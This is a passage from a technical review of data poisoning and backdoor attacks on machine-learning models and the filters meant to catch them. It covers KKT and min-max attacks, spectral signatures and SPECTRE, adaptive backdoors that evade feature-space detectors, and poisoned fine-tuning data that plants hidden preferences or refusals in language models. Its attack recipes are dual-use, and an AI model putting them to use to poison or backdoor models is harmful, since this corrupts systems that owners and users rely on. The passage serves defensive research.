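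The second method, the *KKT attack*, avoids this by choosing in advance the parameters that training should reach. It is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at a minimum. The attacker first looks for decoy parameters that do badly on the test data but reasonably well on the clean training data, since training would never settle on parameters that fit the clean data terribly. To find such parameters, the attacker adds test examples with flipped labels to the clean data and trains on the mixture. The attacker then looks for poisons in F whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at these parameters. The attack by Lu and colleagues described earlier also cancels gradients this way, but doesn't require the poisons to lie in F.

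The *min-max attack* replaces the test loss with the loss on the whole training set. The attacker then tries to raise the same quantity that the defender is lowering, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The algorithm repeatedly finds the point in F with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poisons and takes a training step. On its own, this tends to pick points that the model never learns to fit. Their loss stays high, so they are easy for the loss detector to find, and they do little damage to predictions on clean data. Koh and colleagues therefore also required each poison to have a low loss under a set of decoy parameters.

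### Why two points are enough

With a poisoning budget of 3% of the 4,137 training emails in the Enron data, an attacker has 124 poisoned emails and must choose 5,116 word counts for each. But against a two-class linear classifier, the attacker needs to design only two points and copy them.

A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), where y is +1 or −1. An example contributes −yx to the gradient when yθᵀx is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1. Suppose N poisons with the label +1 all have θᵀx below 1. Their total contribution is minus the sum of their inputs, so the attacker can replace them with N copies of their average without changing the gradient at θ. At the average point, θᵀx is the average of the original values, so it is also below 1 and the copies still contribute. The attacker can likewise replace the poisons labeled −1 with copies of one point, and the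 trained model stays the same.

This works only if the average of feasible points is also feasible. When the filter is fixed, that is true for the centroid, slab, loss and singular-value detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector is an exception, but it cannot detect the copies anyway. In practice the filter changes a little when the poisons move together, usually in the attacker's favour. Koh and colleagues also prove the theorem for logistic regression, and find that a classifier with k classes may need k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

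### What the attacks achieved in 2018

Koh and colleagues ran five detectors one at a time against every attack, letting each delete 5 percent of each class. The table gives the lowest error any detector achieved, so the error was at least this high whichever one the defender chose. Enron is the spam dataset used to test Sever. IMDB contains 25,000 film reviews that the model must classify as positive or negative.

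| Attack, 3 poisons per 100 clean examples | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error from about 3 to 24 percent on Enron and from 12 to 29 percent on IMDB. None of the existing attacks that the researchers tried could evade the detectors, because their designers had not considered a defence. When the researchers adapted the older gradient attack to stay in the feasible set, it still could not push the Enron error above 10 percent. Older papers that reported successful filtering had therefore mostly shown that filters stop attacks that were not designed to evade them.

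The decoy parameters matter most against the loss detector. Without them, a version of the min-max attack reached only 10 percent error on Enron against that detector. The decoy parameters give the poisons a low loss under the final model, so a defender cannot find the poisons by looking for badly fitted examples. Iterative trimming has the same weakness if its search converges to the attacker's model.

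Stronger regularization, which penalizes large parameters, generally raised the error when the defender used the centroid detector, even though it limits how much any one point can change the model. A heavily regularized model has less freedom to fit both the few poisons and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse. The attacks therefore did not depend on overfitting. With weaker regularization, the error from the influence attack fell below 10 percent, but the min-max attack still caused 22 percent.

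The attacker's knowledge mattered against one defence, the loss detector. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, this detector prevented much of the damage, although the attacks still worked against four other detectors. The loss detector depends on the details of the trained model, which the attacker now had to guess. Koh and colleagues suggest that an attacker should choose poisons with a larger margin of safety in response.

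Poisons do so much harm partly because the hinge loss can grow without limit, so one badly misclassified poison can outweigh many clean examples. If the defender could instead minimize the number of misclassified training examples, each poison would count as at most one mistake, and three poisons per 100 clean examples could add at most 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training data. By comparison, the attacks on Enron added about 21 points to the test error. However, minimizing the number of mistakes is computationally hard, and losses that level off bring back the problem of local minima described in the previous section.

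### A bound for a fixed filter

Failed attacks cannot prove that a filter is safe, because someone may find a better attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a way to bound the damage from every attack on a given filter.

Assume that the feasible set F is fixed and the attacker cannot influence it. Take any parameters θ, such as those of a model trained on clean data. The defender's model has the lowest total loss on the clean data and the surviving poisons, so its total is no larger than that of θ. Under θ, each surviving poison costs at most the largest loss found anywhere in F. Losses are never negative, so the loss of the defender's model on the clean data alone is no larger than its total. Together these give

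average clean loss after the attack ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ in F)

The analyst can then choose the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the right-hand side also bounds the error rate. For example, if θ has an average clean loss of 0.02 and no point in F has a loss above 2, then adding 3 percent poisons can cause an error of at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08, or 8 percent. If F contains a point with a loss of 20, the bound rises to 62 percent, which is almost no guarantee.

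The algorithm that searches for the best θ also produces an attack. At each step it finds the worst point in F for the current model, then adjusts the model to that point. If the dataset is large, the collected points form a set of poisons whose total training loss approaches the bound, which no attacker can exceed.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that the loss on clean training data is a good estimate of the loss on test data, and that the filter deletes no clean points that matter much to the model. It also requires a convex loss, and computing it requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for assessing a filter at the design stage, not for guaranteeing the safety of a deployed system.

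### Images and text

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an "oracle" that combines the centroid and slab detectors and knows the true class centroids, which no real defender does. They used two datasets: MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish, which contains photographs of dogs and fish that a neural network had already converted into lists of 2,048 numbers. Even with 30 poisons per 100 clean examples, no attack in the study raised the error above 4 percent on either dataset. The certified limits were 7 percent for MNIST-1-7 and 10 percent for Dogfish.

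On IMDB, an attack evaded the same oracle and raised the error from 12 to 23 percent with only 3 percent poisoned data. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words spread out the clean data, so the filter has to accept points from a large region, but they don't move the two classes further apart. As in the earlier example with 10,000 measurements, a poison can then use all of the permitted distance in a single direction. The slab detector limits this along the line between the centroids, but it restricts the attacker little if the centroids are close together.

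### When the poisons affect the filter

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data. With up to 5 percent poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish were resilient. With 30 percent, an amount that had done very little against the oracle, an attack raised the error from 1 to 40 percent on MNIST-1-7 and from 1 to 22 percent on Dogfish.

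The attack puts nearly all its poisons in one place. If 30 poisons per 100 clean examples all join one of two equal classes, they make up 37.5 percent of that class and move its centroid more than a third of the way toward them. This rotates the line between the two centroids, so the slab detector measures distance in the wrong direction. Poisons that were far outside the original feasible set are then inside the new one.

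With 3 percent poisons, Koh and colleagues found that accounting for how the poisons change the filter added only a few percentage points to the error on Enron. The two studies therefore identify separate weaknesses. A large share of poisons can corrupt the filter itself, but on text even a filter that knows the true centroids fails against a small share.

### Data that resist poisoning

The results on Enron and IMDB don't apply to every dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four strong attacks on seven datasets with no defence. The table shows the most damaging result for a support vector machine, with 3 poisons per 100 clean examples. The last two columns compare the distance between the class averages with the spread of the clean data and with the width of the region where poisons may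 lie. All three are measured in the direction that the clean classifier uses.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Points added by the attack | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
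| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low error on clean data doesn't show that a model is safe from poisoning. Removing the 3 percent of emails closest to the decision boundary brought the clean error on Enron down to 0.2 percent, but the attack did as much damage as before. On Adult, the model makes many mistakes even without an attack, and an attack adds few more.

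Suya and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly. The inputs are single numbers, the two classes are normal distributions with equal spread, and the classifier chooses a cutoff and decides which side is positive. Suppose the classes are centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The clean error is then 2.28 percent. We can use their theorem to calculate the worst that 3 percent of poisons can do:

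- If the poisons must lie within 96 units of zero, the attacker can only shift the cutoff slightly, and the error rises to 2.36 percent.
- If they may lie slightly further out, it becomes cheaper for the classifier to fit the poisons and reverse its decision about which side is positive. The error jumps to 97.7 percent.

A filter that confines poisons to within, say, 20 units of zero would therefore be an excellent defence here. This suggests that filters help by shrinking the region where poisons can lie, not by recognizing poisons. On Enron, combining the centroid and slab detectors shrank this region a great deal, but the attack still raised the error to 28.8 percent, compared with 34.8 percent without the filter.

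Suya and colleagues describe their findings on real datasets as correlations, although when they gradually changed one factor on the digits 1 and 7, the damage also changed gradually. Their theory covers only linear models and attacks that add points to raise the average error. A dataset with widely separated classes may still be easy to poison if the attacker wants to change a single prediction.

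### Would a better detector help?

In 2018, Koh and colleagues doubted that replacing the five crude detectors with a more sophisticated model of clean data would catch the poisons. They pointed out that for many ordinary distributions, including high-dimensional normal distributions, an attacker can substantially shift the averages even if the defender knows the clean distribution perfectly.

Tests on language models have given similar results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) poisoned 2 percent of a set of instructions and responses for training a language model. It screened the data with three text anomaly detectors and a second language model that judged the quality of each example. The anomaly detectors were set to flag 2 percent of the examples, which favored the defender because it matched the true poisoning rate. Most configurations found none of the poisons,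 because the poisons read like ordinary examples on their topic.

Poisons can also still evade loss-based filters by having a low loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested poisons that teach a language model to refuse chosen requests. With 10,000 training examples, 1 percent of them poisoned, deleting the half with the highest loss removed only 48 percent of the poisons, about as many as deleting half at random would. The paper attributes this to the model's safety training, which had already taught it to refuse requests, so the new refusals did not produce a high loss. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that survived 11 data-level defences, including one that had another model paraphrase every example.

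### Judging poisons as a group

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that judging examples one at a time misses how poisoned examples work together. They study models trained on images paired with text, where a small set of poisoned pairs must reinforce one another to change the model despite a much larger number of clean pairs. An attacker can make each poisoned pair look plausible, but cannot remove this joint effect without weakening the attack.

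TraceGuard, their filter, looks for traces of the joint effect in the whole dataset before training. It uses existing models to convert each image and text into a list of numbers, then computes six measurements for each pair, such as how often a phrase in the text recurs elsewhere and whether similar images have similar texts. The filter ranks all pairs on each measurement and looks for those near the top of several combined rankings. It uses the size of that group to decide how much to delete, without needing to know the share of poisons.

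In tests on 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4 percent of the poisons and 5.4 percent of the clean data. The alternative with the highest average poison removal, which uses a vision-language model to check whether each image matches its text, removed 46.9 percent of the poisons and 23 percent of the clean data.

The results support the argument about joint effects only in part. Filtering by a simple score for how well each image matches its own text removed more than 93 percent of the poisons in six of the 19 attacks, so examining pairs one at a time is sometimes enough. In the other 13, it removed less than 27 percent. In 2018, coordination hid the poisons from tests that compare each point with its neighbours, whereas TraceGuard, like the covariance filter, uses coordination to detect them.

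### What a claimed defence should show

A filter should first be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has redesigned the poisons to pass it. *Phantom Transfer*'s paraphrasing test and the 2018 attacks both show that a good result against older attacks is weak evidence of protection against new ones. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) includes a modest test of this kind. Its filter for text-summarization data looks for examples with an unusual influence on the model. When the attacker spread the poisons evenly across the range of influence, the filter caught 73.8 percent of them, down from 90.4 percent. A separate check of the finished models still identified all the poisoned ones.

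An attack that evades the filter can still fail. Li and colleagues let an attacker who knew TraceGuard change both the images and the wording of the poisons. For one backdoor, the filter then caught only 1 percent of the poisons, but the attack's success rate without any defence had also fallen, from 87.4 to 8.1 percent. For another, two alternative phrasings cut the share of poisons caught to 12.7 percent and raised the attack success rate after filtering from 1.6 to 16.5 percent. An evaluation should therefore report the redesigned attack's success rate with and without the filter.

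The share of poisons removed can also mislead. In one of the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 91 percent of the poisons and the attack still succeeded 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. Researchers therefore have to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure how often the attack still succeeds. They should also compare the filter with deleting the same number of examples at random. In one comparison, random deletion left an attack success rate above 87 percent, while TraceGuard left about 4 percent, so its benefit came from which examples it removed.

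Tests should include datasets with little or no poison. Li and colleagues tested one backdoor at different poisoning rates, and TraceGuard missed the poisons at every rate below 5 percent. On clean datasets it deleted 5 to 10 percent of the data, and 20 percent when the data came from a mixture of sources. A defender who doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the data would have to accept that loss every time.

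## Removing outliers in a network's learned features

Most of the outlier tests in the previous section measure a training point by its pixel values, its word counts or another model's description of it. A neural network also computes its own description of each input. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, and the last layer is a linear classifier. Researchers call the list that the classifier receives the input's features, or its learned representation. Two photographs of birds can have very different pixels but similar features, because training favours features that separate the classes.

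Clean-label poisons and backdoors both change how features relate to labels, but they leave different traces in the feature space.

### Clean-label poisons

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. In a *feature collision*, the attacker starts from a photograph b of a dog and searches for an image x that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the fish photograph and f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for x. The first term gives the poison the fish's features, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person sees a dog and labels it as one. Training then has to place the poison on the dog side of the decision boundary, and the fish, whose features are almost the same, can end up there too.

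Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, first tested this on transfer learning, which here means retraining only the last layer of an already trained network for a new task. They trained on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison image. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on the other images fell by only 0.2 points on average, from 99.5 percent. The conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poison.

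A single poison fails when all the layers are trained. The network adjusts its early layers until the poison's features resemble those of its labelled class again, and the target's features stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this with 50 poisons made from different images, each blended with a faint copy of the target. The decision boundary hardly moved, and the target's features moved into the wrong class instead. The network started from pretrained weights, which probably made the attack easier than it would be against one trained from scratch.

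In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used a method called *gradient matching* to attack networks trained from random starting weights. If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the network towards the wrong answer. The attacker cannot set labels, so they alter correctly labelled images until their average gradient points in the same direction. The attacker needs one trained network to do this, but not the rest of the training set.

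| Attack | Victim | Poisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | last layer retrained, dogs and fish | 1 (0.06%) | 100% |
| Feature collision with faint copies | all layers retrained, CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | about 60% |
| Gradient matching | trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 90% |
| Gradient matching | trained from scratch, ImageNet | over 500 (0.05%) | 80% |

ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues usually tested ten targets per experiment, and on ImageNet they trained one network per target, so the 80 percent is a rough figure. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. The attack succeeded only 1.25 percent of the time when it used the plain feature-collision objective under the same CIFAR-10 conditions.

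The poisons worked less well on networks of a different type. In a benchmark that limited pixel changes to 8, poisons made with one type of network succeeded 45 percent of the time against that type and 8 percent against VGG11, another type. Making the poisons with six networks of three types raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35 percent. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a Google service that trains models automatically. The model gave the attacker's label in one of five runs, and the label was among its top five guesses in all five.

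They then tried two defences, the first of which deleted outliers. With 4 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 2,000 of the 5,000 images with the chosen label were poisons. Deleting the most anomalous 10 percent of that class removed 248 poisons on average, while deleting as many images at random would remove 200. The poisons' distances from the class average in the feature space followed nearly the same distribution as those of clean images.

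The second defence was differentially private training, which limits the effect of each example and adds noise to the gradients. Reducing the attack success rate below 15 percent lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Geiping and colleagues used a looser form of the method that limited the gradient of each batch of images instead of each image. They also found that an attacker who knows the noise level can account for it when making the poisons.

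### Why backdoored examples form clusters

A backdoor requires more of the network. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to 250 photographs of planes and labels them as birds. Everything else in the photographs indicates a plane, so the network can fit the label only by giving the mark enough weight to override it. The 250 images then share a strong component in their features that real birds lack. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the poisoned examples as becoming more aligned with one another than with clean examples of the same class.

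Defenders therefore moved the outlier test from the inputs to the network's learned features. The mark may be a single pixel, which is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between photographs, but training amplifies it in the features because it predicts the label so well.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, adapted the covariance filter to search for this shared component:

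1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the features of all the images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these centred features vary most, which is their top singular vector.
4. Score each image by the square of its features' component in that direction.
5. In each class, delete 1.5 times as many images as the largest number of poisons expected, starting with the highest scores.
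6. Retrain the network from scratch on the remaining data.

The method assumes that the poisons lie far enough from the clean images to dominate the variance. Let the clean and poisoned features each have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and let ε be the poisons' share of the class. Tran and colleagues prove that a cutoff on the scores separates nearly all the poisons from nearly all the clean images if

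(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The averages must be about 11σ apart with 5 percent poisons and about 24σ apart with 1 percent. At either distance, the poisons add nearly 6σ² to the variance along the line between the averages.

The covariance filter does not need this condition because it only has to estimate a mean, and poisons that add little variance can't move the mean far. Spectral signatures have to identify the poisoned images. The network may still learn the backdoor from poisons too similar to the clean images to stand out, so the filter's guarantee does not apply to spectral signatures. Tran and colleagues also report that existing robust-statistics methods for protecting a model's average accuracy could not reliably detect the poisons.

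In their experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 marked images, or 5 percent of one class, were enough to make the network misclassify close to 90 percent of marked test images. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93 percent. After deletion and retraining, the network's misclassification rate on marked images was within 1 percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same test failed on raw pixels. Measuring the length of the feature vectors also failed, because the lengths for clean and poisoned images overlapped considerably.

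*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process program code. The backdoors it targets worked every time with only 1 percent of the data poisoned.

### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Activation clustering, also from 2018, splits the features of each class into two groups, making each group as compact as possible. If one group is suspiciously small or the two are clearly separate, the defender treats the class as poisoned. The method assumes that a poisoned class splits naturally into clean and poisoned images and that a clean class has no such split.

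This assumption can fail when poisons are rare. Suppose the clean features follow a normal distribution whose largest standard deviation in any direction is s. Splitting them in half along that direction lowers the average squared distance to the group centre by 0.64s². Separating out poisons that make up a share ε of the data, at distance r from the clean centre, lowers it by ε(1−ε)r². With 3 percent poisons, separating them gives the larger reduction only if r exceeds about 4.7s. Otherwise the method divides the clean images in two and leaves the poisons mixed in with them.

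SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses a weakness of spectral signatures. Spectral signatures scores images along the direction in which a class varies most, but that direction may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Bird photographs, for example, may vary most between close-ups and distant shots. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 100 in that direction and 1 in another. If 3 percent of the images are poisons that lie 20 units from the clean mean in the second direction, they raise its variance only to 12.6. Spectral signatures would then score the images in the first direction and miss the poisons.

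The remedy is to rescale the features so that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. The first direction then has a variance of 1 and the second still has 12.6, so the poisons stand out at nearly 20 standard deviations. But the defender has to estimate the clean variance from poisoned data. An ordinary estimate would give 12.6 for the second direction, and dividing by it would make the variance 1 in every direction and hide the poisons. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimates of the mean and covariance, which a small share of poisons cannot distort much. It assumes that the poisons are a small minority and stand out after this rescaling.

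### Attacks that suppress the separation

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared these defences on CIFAR-10 against six existing attacks and two of its own. Each attack planted its backdoor with 150 images, 0.3 percent of the training set. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over three runs, after the defender deleted the suspicious images and retrained.

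| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 99.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| ISSBA (a different trigger for each image) | 95.3 | 1.1 | 95.3 | 1.0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 93.6 | 40.8 | 62.2 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each image) | 97.5 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 7.7 |
| TaCT (works on images of one class) | 96.5 | 96.4 | 65.2 | 1.7 |
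| Blend (a faint image over the whole picture) | 89.0 | 58.6 | 87.8 | 5.7 |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5 | 93.1 | 97.5 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE stopped all six existing attacks almost completely, while the two older methods were reliable only against BadNets. Activation clustering found about a third of the poisons in each of three attacks, probably because it found nearly all of them in one of three runs and none in the other two. Against TaCT, spectral signatures deleted 63 percent of the poisons, but the roughly 56 that remained were enough for the attack to work as well as before.

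Spectral signatures also deleted more than 4 percent of the clean images. This matches deleting 225 images from each of the ten classes, although the attacker poisoned only one class. Since 225 is 1.5 times the 150 poisoned images, the defender seems to have known how many there were. SPECTRE deleted at most 0.5 percent of the clean images in these tests.

The two adaptive attacks target the cause of the clusters. Qi and colleagues put the trigger on some additional images but left their labels correct. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image, so the poisoned images' features stay closer to those of clean images. To keep the backdoor working, the attacker uses weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than at test time.

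SPECTRE found 6.9 percent of the poisons in the adaptive blend attack, compared with 96.4 percent in the ordinary blend attack. It found none of the adaptive patch poisons. SCAn, a fourth defence based on the same assumption, also failed against both adaptive attacks.

The attack needs both the correctly labelled images and different triggers in training and testing. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found 67 percent of the poisons and cut the attack success rate to 9.1 percent. With the same trigger in training and testing, the attack worked only 52 percent of the time even without a defence. Using fewer poisons did not prevent detection, since SPECTRE still found 84 percent of the ordinary blend poisons when there were only 50.

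These attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisons, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. Even with 150, the best linear boundary in feature space, found using knowledge of which images were poisoned, partly separated them from the clean ones. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove that difference entirely.

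### Isolated examples in gradient space

The defences above look for a group of poisons that resemble one another. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that successful clean-label poisons can be unlike one another. They made 500 gradient-matching poisons and searched for the smallest subset that could carry out the attack on its own. When the network was trained from scratch, this subset was only 8 percent of the poisons, or about 40. In transfer learning it was about 90 percent, because the attacker has to match the gradient of only one layer and more images can be altered to do so.

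Yang and colleagues call these the effective poisons. Each starts from a different image and moves towards the target's gradient. On the way, it is far from both its own class and the other effective poisons, so it has few neighbours early in training. The remaining poisons move less and form larger groups.

Their defence, EPIC, repeats three steps during training, after an initial warm-up:

1. Compute the gradients of the examples in each class and choose a set of medoids, which are examples that lie as close as possible to all the others.
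2. Assign every other example to its nearest medoid in the same class.
3. Drop each medoid that has no examples assigned to it.

EPIC relies on the assumptions that effective poisons are isolated and that the network can do without isolated clean examples. Yang and colleagues prove that training on the larger groups follows a path similar to training on all the data. They report that EPIC makes gradient matching, feature collision and a refinement of feature collision ineffective with only a slight loss of accuracy, and that it runs 6.9 times faster than the best earlier defence. Dropping the highest-loss examples removed more clean data than EPIC did and still missed many of the effective poisons, as expected from the weaknesses of trimmed training.

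Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, but the attacks they name were designed without EPIC in mind. A natural test would borrow the trick that defeated nearest-neighbour detectors and make poisons in near-identical pairs. Each pair would form a small group, and EPIC would keep both poisons. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such pairs still work with small pixel changes.

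### Backdoors and natural features

In 2023, Khaddaj and colleagues argued that no method can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the clean data. Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 bird photographs in a dataset show a coloured ring on the bird's leg. Researchers may ring birds in the region where the photographs were taken, or an attacker may have drawn the rings so that the model will classify any animal with a ring as a bird. If the two datasets are identical, any detector must treat them the same way. Deleting the photographs would discard useful data in the first case, and keeping them would leave a backdoor in the second.

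A similar ambiguity affects the filter for high-dimensional means, since a dataset with 1 percent of its values at 10 can be honest or contaminated. An assumption about the variance limits the filter's error to about √ε, but the ring example has no comparable limit. Whether a ring is a useful clue or an attack depends on where the photographs came from, which the data don't record.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a mathematical example of a poison that works while leaving almost no spike in the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. He studies kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. When the poisons lie at a small distance r from the input that the attacker will use, halving r cuts the spike to about a quarter but barely changes the poisons' effect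 on the prediction. In linear models, the spike can't shrink towards zero while the effect survives. The theorem doesn't cover spectral signatures or SPECTRE, which measure the variance of features rather than the curvature of the loss.

The main objection to the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues is that defenders usually know something about their clean data. The argument rules out a detector that works for every possible clean dataset, but an engineer only needs one that works for a particular collection of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, and they build a detector that assumes the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. That assumption is plausible because a trigger has to override the rest of the image after only a few examples. A defender can also look at the deleted images, and a group of marked planes labelled as birds would be hard to explain without an attack.

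In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE's assumption held for all six attacks designed without regard for feature separation but failed for both attacks designed to violate it. Violating the assumption made the attacks less successful even without a defence, though by different amounts. The blend attack's success rate fell from 89 to 76.5 percent, and to 56.5 percent when Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled images. The patch attack still succeeded 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for BadNets. A defence based on an assumption about features can therefore stop many attacks, but the owner of a dataset cannot rely on it against an attacker who knows about the defence without independent reason to believe the assumption holds.

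### Fine-tuning data for language models

Draganov and colleagues tested feature-space detectors on data for fine-tuning language models, which means training a finished model further on example prompts and good answers. The poisoned examples look like ordinary answers but make the model favour a subject chosen by the attacker, such as a politician or a country. The table gives the percentage of about 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite ...", that the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini answered with the attacker's subject. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

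| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% at random | 78 | 66 | 59 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 64 | 56 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | 78 | 72 | 65 | 36 |
| SPECTRE | 82 | 56 | 57 | 36 |
| Isolation forest | 68 | 50 | 76 | 32 |
| Informed model judge | 68 | 46 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrase every answer | 24 | 32 | 22 | 52 |

An isolation forest is a general-purpose outlier detector that looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. None of the four feature-space detectors did much better than random deletion. However, the conditions were much harder than those these methods were built for. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poisons to stand out from. The detectors also used features from a separate sentence-encoding model, so they could not benefit from how training amplifies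 a trigger. The results show that these detectors fail on such data, but are little evidence of how they would do with a small share of poisons and the trained model's own features. Mixing in clean data also weakens this particular attack.

The informed judge doesn't need most of the data to be clean. Draganov and colleagues gave another language model a full description of the attack, including its target, and asked it to remove the poisoned examples. It flagged between 1.4 and 5.8 percent of the examples, depending on the subject. The same kind of judge found every poisoned example in reconstructions of two earlier covert attacks, so the method can work when a reader who knows the code can see the hidden signal.

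Paraphrasing weakened the attack more. It cut the success rate by about half or more for three subjects, but the rate for the UK was higher than with random deletion. A classifier trained on real examples of the same poisons stopped the attack for Stalin and left success rates of 34 to 56 percent for the other three, but a real defender would not have such examples. Draganov and colleagues lacked the resources for enough repeated runs to test individual differences for significance, so small gaps between rows of the table mean little.

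Audits of the finished model sometimes caught poisoning that the data filters missed. The researchers asked the models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and a second model judged whether something seemed off. It flagged the poisoned model in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30 percent of tests. Asking the model to complete leading phrases such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another over several steps, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

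Direct questions and leading phrases worked much less well on versions of the attack in which the preference appears only when the prompt mentions a related subject. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the preference.

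## Average error and attacks on chosen victims

Most of the guarantees described so far limit either the distance between an estimate and the truth or a model's average error over all inputs. An attacker targeting a particular victim cares about the error on one input or group of inputs, which the average error limits only loosely.

### How much an average allows

If a group makes up a share p of the clean data and the model errs on a share e of its members, the group adds p × e to the average error. A guarantee that the average error stays below B therefore limits the group's error to B/p. If p is B or less, the guarantee does not protect the group at all.

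Under malicious noise, the lowest average error that a deterministic learner can guarantee is ε/(1−ε), which is 1.01 percent when the attacker controls 1 percent of the data. The table shows what this guarantee means for groups of different sizes.

| Group's share of the data | Highest error in the group that the promise allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

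A guarantee of order √ε allows far more error. If ε is 0.01 and the average error may rise by √ε, or 10 percentage points, the model can fail on every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the data.

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patient records, and 1,000 of them come from patients with one rare condition, all correctly labelled "high risk". An attacker adds 1,010 records with these patients' measurements and the label "low risk", which make up 1 percent of the training data. A learner that follows the majority within each group now wrongly labels every patient with the condition "low risk". Its average error rises by only 1 percentage point, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1.01 percent.

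The earlier defences don't help much here. A test that looks only at the inputs gives each poison the same score as the genuine record the attacker copied. A trimmed loss that leaves out 1,010 examples can reach zero if the model labels the group "high risk" and the trimming drops the poisons, but also if the model labels it "low risk" and the trimming drops the genuine records. As with the ringed birds, the data also don't show whether the extra records come from an attacker or from real patients at low risk.

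### Subpopulation attacks in practice

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks of this kind on real datasets. The attacker can only add records and doesn't know the victim's training data, but has a separate dataset from the same distribution. In most of the experiments, the attacker also knows what type of model the victim trains.

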